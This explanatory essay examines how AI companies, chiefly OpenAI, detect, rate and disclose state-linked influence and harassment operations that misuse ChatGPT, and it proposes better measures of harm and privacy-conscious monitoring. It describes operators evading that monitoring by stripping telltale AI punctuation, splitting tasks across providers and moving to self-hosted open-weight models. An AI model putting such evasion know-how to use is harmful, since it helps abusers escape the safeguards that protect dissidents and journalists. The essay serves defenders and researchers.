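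The best evidence comes from matching ChatGPT's output to public posts. In an operation that OpenAI called "Trolling Stone", users generated comments defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A Russian-speaking user used ChatGPT to edit an article about the case on 26 October 2025, and it appeared the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. Small mistakes can also provide evidence, as when someone removed the long dashes from another operation's article, probably to hide that AI had written it, and left a sentence garbled in the version published on a Ghanaian news site.

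Investigators can also use behaviour to link accounts whose text did not come from ChatGPT. In its June report, OpenAI linked two sets of X accounts partly because accounts in both sets had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. Those accounts were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

When OpenAI finds an influence operation, it bans the ChatGPT accounts involved, publishes its findings, and often passes information to other companies or governments. It informed the authorities about both operations it exposed in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

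AI companies' monitoring methods work much better for public posts than for private threats. If a user asks ChatGPT for a threatening message, the company can see the text but not whether the user sent it. OpenAI likewise could not tell whether the supposed Hong Kong consultants sent any of their emails addressed to American officials and policy analysts, or whether anyone replied.

Operators also get caught because they use ChatGPT for paperwork. The Russians that OpenAI exposed in October mostly used it to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut "helped get them caught". More careful operators would write their own reports, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless operators.

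### Six categories of spread

OpenAI usually ends its account of an influence operation with a rating on the Breakout Scale, which has six steps and measures how far an operation's content spreads. The rating depends on how many platforms and communities the operation reaches and whether it gets beyond social media. Ben Nimmo published the scale in 2020 with the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, and later joined OpenAI's investigations team.

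| Category | How far the operation spreads | Examples from OpenAI's 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs" (June) |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Social media comments by "Bogus Bylines" (October) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute, at the low end (August); "Fish Food", at the top (February) |
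| 4 | Mainstream media carry its content | "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell", both at the low end (February); articles by "Bogus Bylines" (October) |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark" (October) |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

A higher category doesn't necessarily mean more readers. "Fish Food" supplied posts to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Its operator generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet had over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers, so the accounts' existing audiences probably mattered more than the wording.

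"No Bell", the operation that Meta's lead exposed, had one Facebook page with about 3,000 followers and several with almost none. It still received a higher rating because African news sites published its articles, many under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", an academic who apparently does not exist. Nobody has published readership figures for the articles. Getting past an editor is an achievement for a propagandist, and the scale takes it into account, but "Fish Food" may have reached many more people.

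In October, the Russian operation "Dark Clark" became the first that OpenAI rated in Category 5. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed it along with an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark's operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Lima and to have told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. According to NPR, this public response made Dark Clark the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had found.

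"Dark Clark" could arguably belong in either Category 5 or Category 6. *The Breakout Scale* puts operations that cause concrete action in Category 6, and a school that holds an event because of a forged email has taken concrete action. But the event was material for the propaganda rather than a reaction to its spread. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had not caused.

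A single numerical rating can't describe the operation's forged email, false leaks and paid researchers equally well. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of the resulting claims led to fact-checks and official denials. The operators also ran a research centre whose Latin American staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

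OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and found that those that placed material in real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. "Bogus Bylines" fits this pattern. Its seven invented journalists published almost 100 articles, while its social media comments drew little response. However, these findings about reach don't show whether the operations changed anyone's mind.

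### A threat with one reader

The Breakout Scale was a sensible compromise because outsiders can fairly easily count the platforms and news stories that carry an operation's content, but they can't survey everyone who saw it. Brookings presented the scale as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted, so it doesn't measure deterrence, which is one such change.

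If an operator sends an exiled journalist a private message naming the street where her mother lives, and the journalist stops publishing, the operation has achieved its sponsor's goal but reached only one person. It hardly qualifies for Category 1, which assumes that content spreads within a community.

Under the wording of Category 6, a reviewer could treat a message telling someone to beat up the target as a call for violence and put it at the top of the scale. A message that only hinted at violence would stay at the bottom, although it might frighten the target just as much.

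Researchers have begun to criticise measures based on spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek virality but has shown limits with others. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) goes further, arguing that influence can be assessed rigorously only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the operation. That standard is right for deterrence, but almost no company report could meet it today, and a team that waited for such proof would often publish too late to help.

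OpenAI seems to have recognised the problem in February. In that month's report, it rated the other three influence operations but did not rate China's "cyber special operations", campaigns against dissidents in which most posts had few readers. In *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, wrote that anyone still judging Chinese operations by likes and retweets was "missing the point". She described the false complaints against dissidents' accounts as "not persuasion in the traditional sense".

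Baker proposed looking at institutional capacity instead, such as the number of staff and accounts and whether the work has become routine. This is a better guide to what an operation might do next, but it measures the attacker's resources rather than the harm to targets. One person with a grudge who ends someone's career does more harm than a large department that frightens nobody. Plans can also exaggerate capacity. The main "Fish Food" user drafted proposals for interference in Africa with annual budgets of up to $600,000, but OpenAI found no sign of matching activity on the ground.

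In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) again played down audience size. The International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts based in Israel, had small audiences but an elaborate website. Investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. OpenAI considered this infrastructure more significant than the number of readers, but still rated the operation by its spread.

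In its June report, OpenAI describes "Tech and Tariffs," an operation that generated political cartoons about American trade policy and comments harassing Chinese dissidents. OpenAI placed it in Category 1 because it found activity on one platform and little engagement. The report's discussion of impact covers false claims about ChatGPT's security and compares them with earlier attacks on rare-earth mining companies. It does not mention the dissidents. They may have ignored the comments completely, but readers cannot tell from the rating whether they did.

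### The labels companies use

How a company classifies a case affects what its staff look for. OpenAI's February report sorts its cases into scams, "virtual targeting" and covert influence operations. It puts the harassment of Chinese dissidents in the last group, alongside fake news pages, and has no separate category for efforts to silence people. Anthropic's pre-release tests also treat profiling dissidents as an influence scenario. In 2025, Anthropic reported an "influence-as-a-service" business that had used Claude to decide when fake accounts should comment on or like posts.

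Google's regular bulletins on influence operations list the YouTube channels it has closed, grouped by the country behind them and the message they promoted. A channel that exists to humiliate one critic is hard to classify this way. In early 2025, Microsoft took legal action against people who had bypassed its AI safeguards to make fake intimate images of celebrities, and described them as a cybercrime network. That description suits a lawsuit about stolen access, but it separates attacks on named women from political influence.

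Meta has the most useful categories for operations that deter people from speaking. In 2021 it adopted separate rules against brigading, in which people coordinate mass comments to harass or silence someone, and mass reporting, in which they file false complaints to get someone's account removed. That year it used the mass reporting rule against a network in Vietnam that had targeted critics of the government. Both rules concern what attackers do to a person, so they apply even if nobody else reads the posts. AI companies could use the same two labels for requests to their models.

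### What monitoring for deterrence would need

The most useful early sign of harassment is probably repeated requests about one named person across separate conversations, though a biographer may make them too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translation or changes to code, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context.

Requests for lookalike accounts, forged screenshots or invented commenters help distinguish a harasser from a biographer. One group in OpenAI's June report asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and for help extracting usernames and turning them into links. These routine tasks look much more worrying alongside the group's requests for insults aimed at Li Ying than they would on their own.

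An AI company holds only the first part of the evidence needed to tell whether an attack worked:

| Evidence | Who holds it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests about one person | AI company | Journalism, research or a genuine complaint |
| Complaints against her account, and any restrictions | Platform | She broke the rules |
| Her posts by subject, before and after the attack | Platform, and partly the public | Illness, a new job or a change in the news |
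| Private threats, pressure on relatives, subjects she dropped | The target | Faulty memory, or a wrong guess about who was responsible |

Records of account restrictions matter because people may post less either because they are locked out or because they are afraid. For example, an exile who normally posts twice a day might post 20 times in the 30 days after an attack begins, instead of 60. If the platform locked her account for 10 of those days, the lock explains 20 of the 40 missing posts. The other 20 are missing because she posted once a day instead of twice on the remaining days. Only this second drop could be a chilling effect, and only if similar people did not also post less that month.

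Hui Bo's case shows why companies need to combine their records. OpenAI could see that X had restricted his account, but only X had the complaints. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the ChatGPT user's claims could be tested only with evidence that platforms hold. If X had compared the dates and sources of the complaints with OpenAI's findings, it might have established why it restricted the account and, if the complaints were false, restored it.

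Someone also needs to interview the targets. OpenAI's February report describes searches for public posts and checks that three accounts were still active, but no interviews with the account owners. Targets could describe private threats and subjects they have stopped discussing, and they might recognise details that mean nothing to an investigator in San Francisco.

Warning a target can also do harm. Learning that a foreign police force is studying her may frighten her more than the insults did, and a mistaken warning would frighten her needlessly. If her account or phone is under surveillance, a message from an AI company could reveal to the attackers that investigators have found them. Human rights groups that know her may be better placed to contact her first, and the message should include something she can use, such as evidence for an appeal against a restriction.

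With this information, a company could report four findings next to the Breakout rating: whether the attack reached the target, whether it caused harm such as a locked account, whether the target said less than comparable people, and whether witnesses said less.

If the ChatGPT user's claims are true, the attacks on the pro-Taiwan X account would count as reaching their target. Hui Bo suffered harm, though its cause is unproven. Li Ying suffered serious harm but kept posting, and nobody has measured whether the followers who left him also posted less. For most cases, the correct entry in the last two columns would be "unknown", which would at least stop readers from assuming that a low Breakout rating means no harm was done.

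### What a single company can see

Sharing records would not help with open-weight models that operators run on their own machines, as the Chinese teams claimed to do, and a strict company may push more operators towards such models. Refusing and banning users is still worthwhile because it slows them down, but after a ban the company can no longer see what they are doing. OpenAI only learned that the campaign against Sanae Takaichi had gone ahead because the user it had refused came back for help with a report.

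Even customers of the large AI companies can divide their work among several of them. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. In *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, Lautman (2026) describes invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. Investigators have not established that those accounts were connected to "Dark Clark".

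A harasser could collect a critic's posts with one company's model and draft complaints with another's, and neither company would see the whole campaign. Companies could compare details such as payment records, web domains and identical text. Comparing the names of targets would catch more operations, but it would also create a shared list of dissidents and journalists under attack. If a government obtained that list by hacking or court order, the list could help the people it was meant to stop. It would be safer to share names case by case, after a company has found other evidence of an operation.

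### Whether monitoring silences users

A company that looks for repeated interest in a named person will sometimes read the conversations of people it wants to protect. An exile who keeps a record of her harasser, with dates, usernames and his relatives' connections to the police, may look like a harasser herself. So may a reporter investigating a minister. If such people suspect that a stranger might read their notes, or that the company might give those notes to the authorities, some will stop asking the company's AI for help.

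Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether monitoring makes chatbot users censor themselves, so the size of the effect is unknown. The closest evidence is from studies of Google searches after the Snowden revelations and of Swiss internet users who read about dataveillance, which found modest effects. Chatbot users may react more strongly because they often explain their problems in full sentences, or less strongly because a conversation feels private.

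Even a small effect could matter with so many users. If a service had a billion users and monitoring made one in a thousand of them ask one fewer question a week, that would be a million fewer questions a week. Many would be trivial, but some would be about abortion, illness or a violent husband. To weigh that loss against protecting a few hundred dissidents, a company has to decide how much each is worth.

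The way a company describes its monitoring may affect how much it chills users, since Stoycheff's notice about surveillance had a chilling effect and her notice about content moderation did not. A company that limits its reviewers to looking for signs of deception and coordinated attack could truthfully tell users so, which should worry them less than a general statement that staff may read their chats. Companies should not use softer words to describe the same practice, however. Researchers could test the effect of wording by randomly showing volunteers different notices and counting how many ask about a sensitive subject.

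Anthropic has described a tool called Clio, which groups conversations by theme and removes identifying details before analysts see the summaries. This works well for studying how millions of people use a model, but less well for finding harassment, because removing names also removes the evidence that a user keeps returning to the same person. As a practical compromise, software could count these returns without showing anyone the text, and a human reviewer could read the conversations only if the same account has also asked for false identities, forged evidence or mass complaints.

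OpenAI protects bystanders in its published reports by redacting documents and blurring comments from unrelated users. It has said it tries to detect threats without disrupting ordinary users' work. But its February and June reports omit how many conversations investigators opened and found to be innocent, how long they kept those conversations, and how many banned users successfully appealed. Companies could publish those figures without revealing anything about the people involved, and outside auditors could check a random sample.
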